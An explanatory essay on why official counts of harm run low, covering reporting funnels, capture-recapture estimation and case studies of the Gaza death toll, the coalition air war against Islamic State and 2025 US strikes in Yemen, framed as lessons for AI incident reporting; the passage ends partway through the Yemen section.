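# Why official counts of harm run low, and what that means for AI incident reporting

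## What an undercount is and how it can be measured

Organisations that cause harm, or that have to report it, usually record less of it than outsiders find. The US-led Coalition against Islamic State has confirmed that its actions killed 1,475 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while the casualty-tracking organisation Airwars puts the number at 8,264 to 13,360 (*U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*). Similar gaps appear in counts of medicine side effects, medical device failures, hospital injuries and deaths in police hands. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring some AI companies to report serious incidents, and readers of the resulting figures will want to know how much of the harm they include.

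An *undercount* is a recorded number of harms that is lower than the number that occurred. The *reporting rate* is the share of harms of a given kind that end up in a given record. For example, if 1,000 patients suffer a side effect and the regulator's files contain 50 of those cases, the reporting rate is 5%. A disagreement between two counts does not prove that the smaller one is an undercount, because the larger one may contain duplicates or mistakes, or use a looser definition. Both counts need to be checked.

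A count of harm depends on how cases get into the record. In *passive reporting*, an organisation waits for someone to send in a report. In *active search*, it looks for harms in records, in the field or in system logs, whether or not anyone reported them. *Exposure* is the amount of use or activity in which harm could occur, such as prescriptions, miles driven or conversations with a chatbot. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some definitions, nearly did. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

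### How harms drop out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database of AI incidents as a funnel with six filters, all of which a harm must pass. The last column below follows 1,000 harms through the funnel, using a made-up pass rate of 80% at each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | How a harm can fail | Left of 1,000 |
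|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable and someone notices it | A faulty score costs people loans and none of them suspects anything | 800 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | The applicants blame the bank's staff | 640 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record and it survives | The company deletes its logs after a month | 512 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | A settlement binds the victim to silence | 410 |
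| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language the editors do not search | 328 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The event was a near miss and the database excludes those | 262 |

If a case must pass through six steps to reach the database, and each step passes on 80% of the cases it receives, about 26% (0.8⁶) are recorded. The database misses almost three quarters of cases even though no single step looks alarming. Repairing one step does not help much. Out of 1,000 cases, a law that made disclosure perfect and changed nothing else would raise the number recorded from 262 to 328.

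A *reporting threshold* is the severity or type of event at which a duty to report begins. A high threshold excludes cases at the scope stage even if everyone reports honestly. A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects those who report promptly from some penalties, and it is meant to let more cases through the disclosure filter.

The cases that are recorded are also unrepresentative. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking, well-resourced individuals to be recorded most easily, as when an American chatbot produces something shocking, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. Their example of a harm likely to go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually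 replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

This can strongly skew the record. Suppose that half of the 1,000 harms are sudden and visible and pass each filter 95% of the time, while the other half are slow and diffuse and pass 65% of the time. The average is still 80%. After six filters, the database holds about 368 of the visible harms and 38 of the diffuse ones. Sudden harms then make up about nine-tenths of the records, though they were only half of the harms that occurred. Scaling up all the counts by the overall reporting rate would correct the total but leave these proportions unchanged.

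A database does supply a *lower bound*, a number that the true total cannot be below. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way. The bound holds only if the entries are real and each event appears once.

### What a rising count can mean

Mengesha and colleagues make a further point about raw counts, which is that each one mixes three quantities. Written out, the relation is:

recorded count = exposure × harm per use × reporting rate

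If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a year and one in 10,000 does harm, there are 1,000 harms, and at a reporting rate of 10% the database gains 100 entries. If it gains 200 the following year, people may have held twice as many conversations, the chatbot may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have taken an interest in the subject and raised the reporting rate to 20%. It is impossible to tell from the count alone which explanation is right, and each calls for a different response. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, for instance, that the number of chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell even though the total rose.

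Demographers use the same relation for war deaths. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the reported deaths by the reporting rate to get the true number, then divide that by the population at risk to get a death rate. Finding the reporting rate is the hard part, and in their model the assumption about it adds more uncertainty to the final result than the age and sex pattern of the deaths does.

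An analyst can measure a trend correctly from counts that run low if the reporting rate stays the same, because the rate cancels when this year's count is divided by last year's. If harms rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and 10% are reported each year, the number of entries rises from 100 to 150. The 50% increase is correct, although both totals are far too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this, on the condition that the method of measurement stays fixed.

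A changing reporting rate does not cancel out when counts from different years are compared. If harms fall from 1,000 to 700 while the reporting rate doubles from 10% to 20%, recorded harms rise from 100 to 140, and the problem appears to be getting worse when it is improving. New laws and bursts of press coverage can both raise the reporting rate, and they tend to come when people most want to know the trend.

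The cancelling can also fail in a less obvious way, when the mix of harms changes. In the example with visible and diffuse harms, about 405 of 1,000 cases reached the database. Suppose the filters and the total stay the same, but diffuse harms now make up three quarters of the cases. Only about 240 would then reach the database. The count falls by about 40%, even though the reporting rate for each kind of harm hasn't changed, because more of the cases are of a kind that seldom gets recorded. A trend is therefore most reliable within one narrowly defined kind of event.

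### Ways to test a count

The simplest way to measure an undercount is to compare the list with a second one compiled by other means. The share of entries on the second list that also appear on the first is an estimate of the first list's reporting rate. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) did this in Gaza during the war between Israel and Hamas that began on 7 October 2023. MSF (2025) asked 436 households of its Palestinian staff about deaths in the family, then searched the Gaza Ministry of Health's public database of violent deaths for each one, using identity number, name and birth date. Staff of a medical charity are not typical of the population, so the result may not hold for everyone else.

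A field survey asks a random sample of households the same questions, so it can find harms that never reached any record. Its results depend on the sample and on people's memories, and interviewers cannot question a family with no survivors. In a review of records, trained readers go through files that people made for another purpose, such as patient charts or system logs. They look for harms that nobody reported as such, but can find only what someone wrote down.

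These methods can produce very different counts for the same group. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* (Jamaluddine, Jaffal and colleagues, 2026) followed 17,713 refugee women in Gaza who were pregnant on 8 October 2023 and had registered for antenatal care with UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. The study counted deaths from any cause during pregnancy or in the 42 days after it. UNRWA's electronic health records contained none. Nurses then telephoned the women whose outcomes were missing from those records, and the calls identified 67 deaths. The ministry's lists included 35 of the 67, which implies a reporting rate of about 52%.

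The telephone survey also missed deaths. The ministry's lists contained 101 deaths among the 4,651 women who refused to answer or could not come to the phone, a rate of 2,172 per 100,000 women. The rate was only 513 among the women whose outcomes the researchers knew, because a woman who has died, perhaps with her family, cannot answer the phone. If the researchers had assumed that the women who did not respond were like the others, they would have reported little more than half the death rate they found by combining the sources.

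### Estimating the cases on no list

Combining sources still leaves out the cases that appear on none of them. Capture-recapture estimates a total that includes these unseen cases, from the overlap between separate lists. The name comes from the counting of animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later catches a second batch; the fewer marked fish in the second batch, the larger the population must be. For deaths, let n1 be the number of names on one list, n2 the number on another, and m the number on both. The estimated total is:

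N = (n1 × n2) / m

Suppose a hospital lists 60 deaths, a newspaper lists 50, and 30 names appear on both lists. Then N = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100. The reasoning is the same as in the second-list test. The hospital has 30 of the newspaper's 50 names, or 60%, so if it catches 60% of all deaths, its own 60 names must come from a total of 100. The two lists together contain 80 different people, which leaves 20 whom neither recorded.

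The formula depends on three assumptions. One is that the lists are independent, meaning that a death on one list is no more and no less likely to be on the other. If the newspaper gets some of its names from the hospital, the overlap might grow from 30 to 40, and the estimate would drop to 75. That is too low, because the extra overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. The estimate can also be too high. If families write to the newspaper mainly because the hospital has left a relative out, the overlap might be only 20, and the estimate would rise to 150.

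The records also have to be matched correctly, which is difficult when names are spelled differently or birth dates are missing. If a clerk overlooks five of the 30 true matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 120, whereas false matches lower it.

The remaining assumption, that every case has an equal chance of capture, is probably the one that real harms violate most often. Imagine 100 deaths, 50 in a city where each list catches 90% and 50 in remote villages where each list catches 10%. Each list then has 50 names, about 41 of which appear on both, and the formula estimates 61 deaths. The estimate is too low because both lists miss most of the village deaths, which has the same effect as if one list had copied from the other. Estimates from news-based databases of AI incidents can be too low for the same reason, because the filters that keep a diffuse harm out of one database tend to keep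 it out of others.

*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists of dead protesters. Two of them drew on social media, so the researchers could not be sure the lists were independent. They also thought it possible that none of the lists reached the smaller towns. A third list helps with dependence. Three lists sort deaths into eight groups, from "on all three" to "on none", and researchers can count the deaths in seven of them. A statistical model can then account for links between pairs of lists, such as two compilers reading the same posts, when it estimates the size of the eighth group. Adding a third list does not solve the problem of towns that no list covers.

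### The death toll in Gaza

One large and much-disputed application is to deaths in the Gaza war. In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025) estimated deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 from three lists: the dead whom the health ministry had identified in hospitals and morgues, responses to the ministry's online survey asking people to report dead relatives, and obituaries on social media. They included only people whose deaths were confirmed by relatives, a morgue or a hospital, the lead author told Al-Monitor (2025).

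Their estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. LSHTM's *Gaza*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where the researchers worked, gives the ministry's total for the period as 37,877. The ministry had therefore recorded about 59% of the estimated deaths and missed 41%. The same gap is 70% when expressed as a share of the official total.

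The weakest assumption is that the lists are independent. Two of the three came from the ministry, which had set up its online survey to find more of the dead. If relatives mostly reported people the hospitals had missed, the overlap would be too small and a simple calculation would give too high an estimate. The estimate would be too low if the families who had been to a hospital were also the ones who knew about the form. Jamaluddine and colleagues dealt with this by fitting several models, each with different links between the lists, and averaging the results. The choice of model matters a good deal, since the confidence intervals across the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the bottom of that range is well above 37,877, so it is much more certain that there was an undercount than how large it was.

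A household survey then tested the result with a different method. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) sent interviewers to 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Each respondent first listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, then said who was alive, dead, missing or gone. This order makes it harder to add a dead cousin from another household. Among 9,729 people, respondents reported 393 violent deaths. After weighting the sample to match the pre-war population, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same fifteen months was 49,090, or 34.7% lower.

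The two totals cover different periods, so the reporting rates are the better comparison. These are close, at 59% up to June 2024 in the capture-recapture study and 65% up to January 2025 in the survey. The survey used none of the ministry's lists, so the agreement gives some support to both estimates. The 52% from the study of pregnant women also suggests an undercount, though that study tested something slightly different, whether women appeared on the ministry's list of *named* dead. At the end of June 2024 that list had 28,185 entries, about 9,700 fewer than the ministry's overall total, so a woman could be missing from the list and still be counted in the total.

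A further estimate, by Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues, puts conflict deaths at 78,318 by the end of 2024. They describe its closeness to the survey as "robust mutual validation", but it adds little confirmation because they took their reporting rates from the capture-recapture study. Their estimate is still useful because they let the rates differ by age and sex. The reporting rate averages 86% for men aged 45 to 59 and is lowest for people aged 60 and over, so the ministry's undercount was uneven as well as large.

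The household survey has known gaps that would tend to make its estimate too low. Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people displaced from those places instead. Households without a surviving member aged 16 or over could not take part, and the estimate treats all of the roughly 12,200 missing people as alive. The estimate could also be too high, because a single interview team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Without that team's data, the estimate falls to 64,100, still far above the official count.

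The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin reanalysed the survey's released data and argued that flaws in the sampling may have inflated the toll, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*. They also warn that the survey may have counted some deaths twice, as Eyal (2026) reported in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. Spagat and colleagues had told respondents to name only members of their own household, which protects against two related families reporting the same death but not against two teams interviewing the same family. The households in the sample were also smaller than the pre-war average (4.9 people against 5.5), whereas one would expect larger households if people had been adding relatives. For such errors to explain the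 whole gap, however, about a third of the violent deaths in the sample would have to be spurious, and the capture-recapture study, which used no household interviews, would have to be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction.

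## The air war against Islamic State: military assessments and independent counts

Unlike the health ministry in Gaza, which counted deaths that another party had caused, the US-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) had to count the civilians killed by its own bombs. It began bombing ISIS in Iraq and Syria in August 2014 and left most of the ground fighting to Iraqi and Syrian partners, so it had few people who could inspect bombed sites in person. It published a running total of the civilians it had killed, with a sentence or so on each case it accepted or rejected. Reporters later obtained many of the underlying files, which make it possible to trace a report of civilian deaths through the coalition's process and see at what stage it was dropped.

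### How the coalition assessed a report

The US military sometimes learned of civilian deaths and injuries from a pilot or video analyst who noticed a civilian and told a superior. Otherwise the reports came from outside the military, through residents, journalists, social media or monitoring groups such as Airwars. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an independent assessment that Congress required and the research organisation RAND carried out, describes both routes.

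A small team called a civilian casualty cell then made an initial assessment. It noted the date, time and place of the alleged deaths and searched the coalition's strike logs for a matching attack. If it found none, it could close the case. Otherwise, it asked the unit that carried out the attack for video, chat messages and any damage assessment, and compiled a "credibility assessment". An official then decided whether it was "more likely than not" that coalition action had killed or injured civilians, which Defense Department officials interpreted as a probability of 51%. The coalition called cases that met this standard "credible" and those that did not "non-credible". Commanders could choose to order a fuller investigation. From 2016 the coalition published its decisions monthly, and only deaths in credible cases counted toward the total.

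Most outside reports failed at the matching step. According to CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2018), a monthly report from the campaign's headquarters, the coalition finished 218 assessments in December 2017. It accepted six, found five to be duplicates and rejected the other 207. Of the first 100 rejections listed, about half failed because the coalition found no strike of its own in the area, and nearly all the rest because the report gave too little detail about time and place. Only five had reached a review of strike video. The headquarters said that "non-credible" often meant a lack of evidence, and that it did not rule out civilian deaths in these cases. Even so, undecided cases add nothing to the running total, just like disproved ones.

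The matching step works only if the logs are complete. An Air Force captain who assessed allegations told the journalists Khan and Gopal that the military could account for every weapon it used, but their article *The Uncounted* (2017) describes strikes missing from the log. Analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit a water plant in the Iraqi town of Qaiyara, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, but the coalition had itself posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. It had also posted a video of a hit on the town's main bridge, which was missing from the log. A spokesman explained that aircraft had made several strikes there within an hour and that the log included only one.

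McNerney and colleagues heard similar accounts from military staff. People typed some log entries by hand, some members of the casualty cell had no access to the classified network with the official damage assessments, and one official had to fly to another country for a copy of an old video database. "We called it a hot mess," McNerney said of the data management in Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022).

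Better location data could lead the coalition to accept some of the alleged harm. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that after Airwars sent coordinates and annotated satellite images for a group of alleged incidents, the coalition found three matching strikes and accepted one death and one injury. Local people had alleged 10 to 20 deaths.

Even a case that passed every test could be missing from the total. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing four members of the Razzo family. The coalition posted video of the strike online and described the target as a car-bomb factory. The following month its assessors judged the report of civilian deaths credible and recommended a full investigation. But the coalition left the four deaths out of its public count, which a spokesman later called "an administrative oversight". When Khan and Gopal asked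 about the strike, a press officer replied that the log for that date was empty. The coalition confirmed the strike 15 months after it happened. Few Iraqis could have pressed a claim as hard as Basim Razzo, who survived the strike, spoke fluent English, had relatives at American universities and had taken a nine-page dossier to the US embassy.

### The two totals

By March 2022 the coalition had confirmed 1,437 civilian deaths, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties*. Airwars' estimate for the campaign is 8,220 to 13,294. (Both have since risen slightly.)

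Airwars researchers collect claims from local news, social media, international press, non-governmental organisations, armed groups and the militaries themselves. They sort the claims into incidents, record a minimum and a maximum number of deaths for each, and compare the time and place with known coalition strikes. They then grade each incident by how good the reporting is and how clearly it points to the coalition. Airwars gives these results:

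| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The coalition has accepted responsibility, or two or more credible sources report the harm and coalition forces probably or certainly acted nearby | 1,538 | 8,220–13,294 |
| Weak | Only one source makes the claim | 434 | 2,391–2,815 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 778 | 7,870–12,564 |
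| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or someone else was probably responsible | 233 | 696–1,083 |

Airwars includes only the top row in its published estimate. Local sources blamed the coalition for at least 19,182 deaths in all, so the estimate leaves out more than half of the alleged deaths. The coalition probably caused some of the contested deaths, and omitting them lowers the estimate, though any false or exaggerated claims in the top row would raise it.

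Airwars could not settle such questions by visiting the sites, because ISIS held most of the bombed areas. Airwars' *Cause For Concern* (2015) describes access as almost impossible and the resulting claims as fragmentary. A "fair" grade therefore means that separate sources agree, even if no investigator has seen the site. Capture-recapture would not work either, because it assumes that the two lists are independent, whereas Airwars passes its cases to the coalition and upgrades them when the coalition accepts them.

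Most of the gap between the coalition's total and Airwars's comes from incidents that the coalition has never accepted, and a smaller part comes from the coalition's lower death tolls per incident. The coalition counts 1,437 deaths in 342 incidents, an average of about 4.2 deaths each. Airwars counts 4.5 times as many incidents, with an average of 5.3 to 8.6 deaths each.

Some of those incidents had not yet been assessed. The coalition had 603 open reports at the start of December 2017 and 406 at the end of the month. In February 2018, *Over 5,000 civilian deaths unaccounted for in US-led strikes in Iraq, Syria* cited Airwars' director, Chris Woods, as saying that half of all allegations still awaited assessment. The coalition had 321 open reports at the end of April. It received another 269 in May and had 314 open at the end of that month.

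Working through the backlog did little to close the gap. The coalition assessed 653 cases across December 2017, April 2018 and May 2018, and accepted 16 of them, or 2.5%. In the March 2022 release, it accepted ten of 68 cases and acknowledged 18 deaths. Airwars had recorded 45 to 166 deaths for the same 68 cases.

The share of deaths that the coalition acknowledged rose during the war. In November 2016, The Intercept's *Pentagon Civilian Casualty Toll in ISIS War a Fraction of Independent Estimates* reported an official total of 119 and an Airwars minimum of 1,787, so the coalition had acknowledged about 7% of that minimum. The share was 14% by February 2018 (841 of 6,137) and is about 17% for the totals above. The official count grew twelvefold after November 2016, while Airwars' minimum grew less than fivefold. Although the official figures were all too low, anyone who used them to judge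 how fast civilian deaths were rising would have overstated the increase.

### A field count of 103 strikes

Khan and Gopal tested the official count on the ground. Human rights groups had investigated individual strikes before, but usually only a handful that were already notorious for civilian deaths. Such cases cannot show how often strikes kill civilians, because they leave out the strikes that killed none. Khan and Gopal instead chose three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited every site there that aircraft had hit while ISIS was in control, 103 in all.

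They worked street by street and used before-and-after satellite images to avoid missing any ruins. They excluded houses that ground fighting or demolition had destroyed. At each site they interviewed neighbours and survivors, looked for bomb fragments, and searched the rubble for weapons, ISIS literature or remains of fighters. They checked every alleged civilian death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

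About one in five of the sampled strikes had killed a civilian. The coalition's own data listed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate in the sample was 31 times as high. Khan said in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the sample included 75 civilian deaths and that the coalition had acknowledged none of them.

The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts in Qatar. The analysts found that 30 of the 103 sites were within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log, and classed these as probable coalition strikes. Six of the 30 had killed a total of at least 21 civilians. Within 600 metres of a logged strike there were 65 sites, and strikes on 15 of them had killed a total of at least 54 civilians. The share of strikes that killed civilians was therefore 20% using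 the 50-metre radius and 23% using the 600-metre radius, so Iraqi strikes cannot explain the result.

The "31 times" figure is less certain than the 75 missing deaths. Six deadly strikes out of 30 are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 39%, though even 8% would be about 12 times the official rate. More seriously, all 103 sites were in built-up areas, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes also hit targets in open country, where fewer civilians would have been nearby. That would make the ratio too high for Iraq as a whole.

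Khan and Gopal give several reasons why their figure could be too low. The sample left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, and it ended before a rule change in December 2016 let more commanders order strikes. The coalition also had unusually good informants in this part of Iraq. And the families of ISIS members had fled or were in detention, so nobody was there to report the deaths of their children. It is hard to say whether the figure is too high or too low overall. But the coalition had reported none of the individual deaths in the comparison, and that finding does not depend on how typical the three areas were.

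Airwars had missed deaths too. In downtown Qaiyara, where 13 of 40 strikes had killed 43 civilians, Khan could match only two sites with certainty to Airwars' records. One family had lost two children, aged 8 and 5, in a strike that appeared in no public database. Woods told Khan and Gopal that Airwars might be missing many deaths in Iraq, because local reporting there was weaker than in other countries it covered.

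### Inside the assessment files

In 2017 Khan began requesting the military's own records under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2018 lawyers at the Reporters Committee (2022), a press-freedom organisation, sued the Defense Department on her behalf. The requests and lawsuit produced 1,311 credibility assessments, out of at least 2,866 for strikes between September 2014 and January 2018.

Khan (2021) reports in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that assessors found 216 of the 1,311 cases credible, about 16%. They visited the site of a strike in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. A military spokesman said that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. That is a fair explanation for the period when ISIS held the ground, but Khan and her colleagues at The New York Times visited almost 100 of the sites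 in Iraq and Syria, many of them years before the files came out.

About a quarter of the rejected cases lacked a specific location or a time within 48 hours. More than half failed because assessors found no matching strike or too many possible ones. Some of these searches were poor. *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that assessors gave up on a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the place, which Google Maps spelled "Sihah". In another case they looked for two places, "Al-Bab" and "Al-Gharbi", when the report was about one, Al-Bab Al-Gharbi. An officer checking a report of a strike on a funeral searched the logs for attacks near a cemetery, but the mourners had gathered at the family's home, as is usual in Iraq. Khan found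 that 11 people had died there.

Even when a claim matched a strike, assessors often rejected it after reviewing video. On 6 January 2017 bombs hit three family homes in Mosul and killed 16 civilians. The assessors had 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians in it and rejected the claim. The military acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries from the Times. Short clips are poor evidence that no one died, because rescuers often held back for fear of a second strike and filming ended before anyone carried out the bodies. In other cases there was no video, and assessors treated its absence as a reason to reject the claim.

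The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it too. One special operations unit dismissed a claim of up to nine deaths near the Syrian city of Raqqa in a single paragraph that gave no details of what its footage showed. An analyst told Khan anonymously that when superiors knew they had hit a bad target, they would tell camera operators to look elsewhere. That is one person's account, but nothing in the procedure would have prevented that practice.

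Even when the military accepted that a strike had killed civilians, it often counted too few. In July 2016 US special forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported 85 dead fighters. The military later concluded that between 7 and 24 of the dead were civilians. Khan's team collected names from surviving villagers, checked them against other sources, and found that more than 120 civilians had died. Where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground, official death tolls roughly matched theirs. At the other accepted sites that the Times visited, the toll was nearly double the official one. The team needed an exact location and living witnesses, so these sites were not a random sample and are only a rough guide to the rest.

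### What the military's own reviews concluded

In December 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, ordered a study of civilian casualties from air and artillery strikes between 2015 and 2017. According to the Department of Defense's later summary, the study team looked at 191 incidents in the war against ISIS that the military had accepted as credible. Outsiders were the source for only 23 (12%), but outside reports accounted for 58% of the casualties that the military identified in those years. If the two figures cover the same cases, incidents reported by outsiders averaged about ten times as many casualties as those the military noticed itself.

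McNerney and colleagues explain why. Military sources were good at finding incidents in which one or two people walked or drove into view, because an overhead camera easily picks them up. They were worst at detecting civilian casualties from strikes on buildings, which tend to kill the most people, because a camera cannot see through a collapsed roof. In Afghanistan in 2010, reviews of aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

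This weakness affected the "more likely than not" test. McNerney and colleagues found that when a strike had hit a building, assessors often rejected a report because the video showed no civilians. In practice, they were requiring positive proof. Suppose that local accounts make it 60% likely that civilians died in a building, and that video misses nine such cases in ten. Seeing no civilians on the video should lower the probability only to about 57%, which still passes the test, but the assessors would have rejected the case.

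In March 2017, for example, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa, believing that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. The military rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no images to confirm them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including relatives of the dead, and learned that civilians had been living in the school. The military reversed its decision. McNerney and colleagues concluded that the way officials applied the test produced "a systemic under-counting of civilian casualties in some cases".

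Civilian deaths also go unreported when the people who ordered a strike believe they killed fighters, since they have no reason to report a civilian death. Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* quotes a footnote in which two members of the Joint Staff team made this point, dissenting from the main text. They expected "a systematic undercounting" of such mistakes because soldiers are generally unaware of them. Khan's figures fit this. The military's files mention mistaken identity in 4% of cases, but it was a major factor in 17% of the incidents her team visited and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there.

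One of the dissenters, Larry Lewis, told Khan that the Joint Staff had cut almost all of his analysis of the assessment files. He later co-wrote the RAND report, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Even so, both used records and interviews from inside the military, and both found that it was missing cases. The Joint Staff team recommended that the military consider a standard procedure for all commands, perhaps with review boards one level above the unit involved, according to Army Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates, reports civilian war* (2019). In January 2022 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a new centre for civilian protection, whose tasks included writing reporting procedures.

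### Could the outside counts be too high?

Coalition commanders thought outside counts of civilian deaths were too high. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had led the campaign, wrote in September 2017 that reports of civilian casualties were "vastly inflated" and that critics relied on scant information from questionable sources. The Obama administration had argued earlier that outside counts of drone strike deaths included militants' propaganda, and that the government had intelligence outsiders lacked. Monitors can overcount civilian deaths from coalition strikes. A dead fighter's family may call him a civilian, two reports of one strike may look like two strikes, and in a battle like Mosul's it can be hard to tell a coalition bomb from Iraqi artillery.

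Many researchers think an earlier independent count of deaths in Iraq was badly wrong. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006), a household survey published in The Lancet, estimated about 601,000 violent deaths between the US-led invasion and July 2006 (interval 426,000 to 794,000). The Iraq Family Health Survey, by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths to June 2006 (interval 104,000 to 223,000). Iraq Body Count, which uses press reports and official records, counted about 48,000 civilian deaths over the same period.

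The two surveys measured the same thing, but their intervals are far from overlapping. The Lancet team interviewed 1,849 households in 47 places and recorded 300 violent deaths after the invasion. Each of these deaths represented about 2,000 in the final estimate, so any bias in the choice of homes was scaled up too. Critics including Michael Spagat, who later led the household survey in Gaza, argued that the interviewers had favoured homes near main streets, where bombs and gunfire were more common. The Iraq Family Health Survey covered 9,345 households in nearly 1,000 places, so a few unrepresentative places would affect it much less. Its weakness is a risk of undercounting, because its teams found about a tenth of their chosen places too dangerous to enter and had to estimate deaths there. The larger survey is still the better guide, and the Lancet figure was probably several times too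 high.

That dispute gives little reason to think Airwars is too high in the same way, because Airwars does not scale up from a sample. A false incident in its records adds only the deaths listed for that incident. The count most similar to Airwars in the Iraq dispute is Iraq Body Count, which produced the lowest of the three figures, less than a third of the larger survey's estimate. Part of that difference is because the survey included fighters and Iraq Body Count did not, but a count of published reports also misses any death that no published report mentions. Khan and Gopal found such deaths in Qaiyara.

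The dispute does not help assess attribution, Airwars' weakest point. Iraq Body Count recorded violent civilian deaths whoever caused them, while Airwars has to decide who dropped the bomb. Fieldwork is a better test of attribution. McNerney and colleagues report that in Raqqa, Airwars, Amnesty International and other groups combined local reports and satellite images with three months of fieldwork and estimated 774 to 1,600 civilian casualties, compared with the coalition's 240. Airwars helped produce that estimate, so it is only a partial check. In Afghanistan, the count came from the United Nations mission rather than Airwars. The mission, which interviews victims, witnesses and medical staff, attributed 559 civilian deaths in 2019 to international forces, while the US military acknowledged 108.

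Errors in Airwars' records would also have to be very common to explain the gap between its count and the coalition's in Iraq and Syria. If half of the deaths in its minimum estimate never happened or were not caused by the coalition, about 4,100 would remain, nearly three times the coalition's count of 1,437.

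## US strikes in 2025: missing incidents and excluded categories

The coalition against ISIS published one total for all its members, which did not show how many civilians the United States alone had killed. Congress has since required the defense secretary to report each year on civilian casualties from US military operations in the previous year, under Section 1057 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2018. Few other countries publish anything similar. The report on 2025 lists each strike that the Defense Department accepts caused civilian casualties, so it can be compared directly with outside counts.

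The Pentagon sent its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* to Congress on 10 August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Officials put the toll for 2025 at 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in Yemen. They used the same "more likely than not" test as in the war against ISIS. They found no civilian casualties from the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites or from that year's operations in Iraq and Syria.

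They also accepted nine deaths from 2018. Eight people died in a ground operation in the Iraqi town of Al Baghdadi, and an air strike near El Burr in Somalia killed the ninth, a teenage boy. US Africa Command had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child. It reopened the case after civil society groups sent new information, then re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people. A year's total can keep growing long after publication, so the figure of 153 may rise too.

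### The Yemen strikes, one by one

From 15 March to 6 May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of the north. Airwars compared its own records with the official ones in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The table adds the toll for Saada from a separate entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*.

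| Strike | Official deaths | Airwars' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh's home in Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3–4 at first |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | at least 84 |
| Migrant detention centre in Saada, 28 April | 68 | 68 |
| These three strikes | 153 | at least 155 |
| Whole campaign | 153 | at least 224 |

(The department's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured at Saada, while the text below it has the two numbers the wrong way round. Only the table's version adds up to the official total.)

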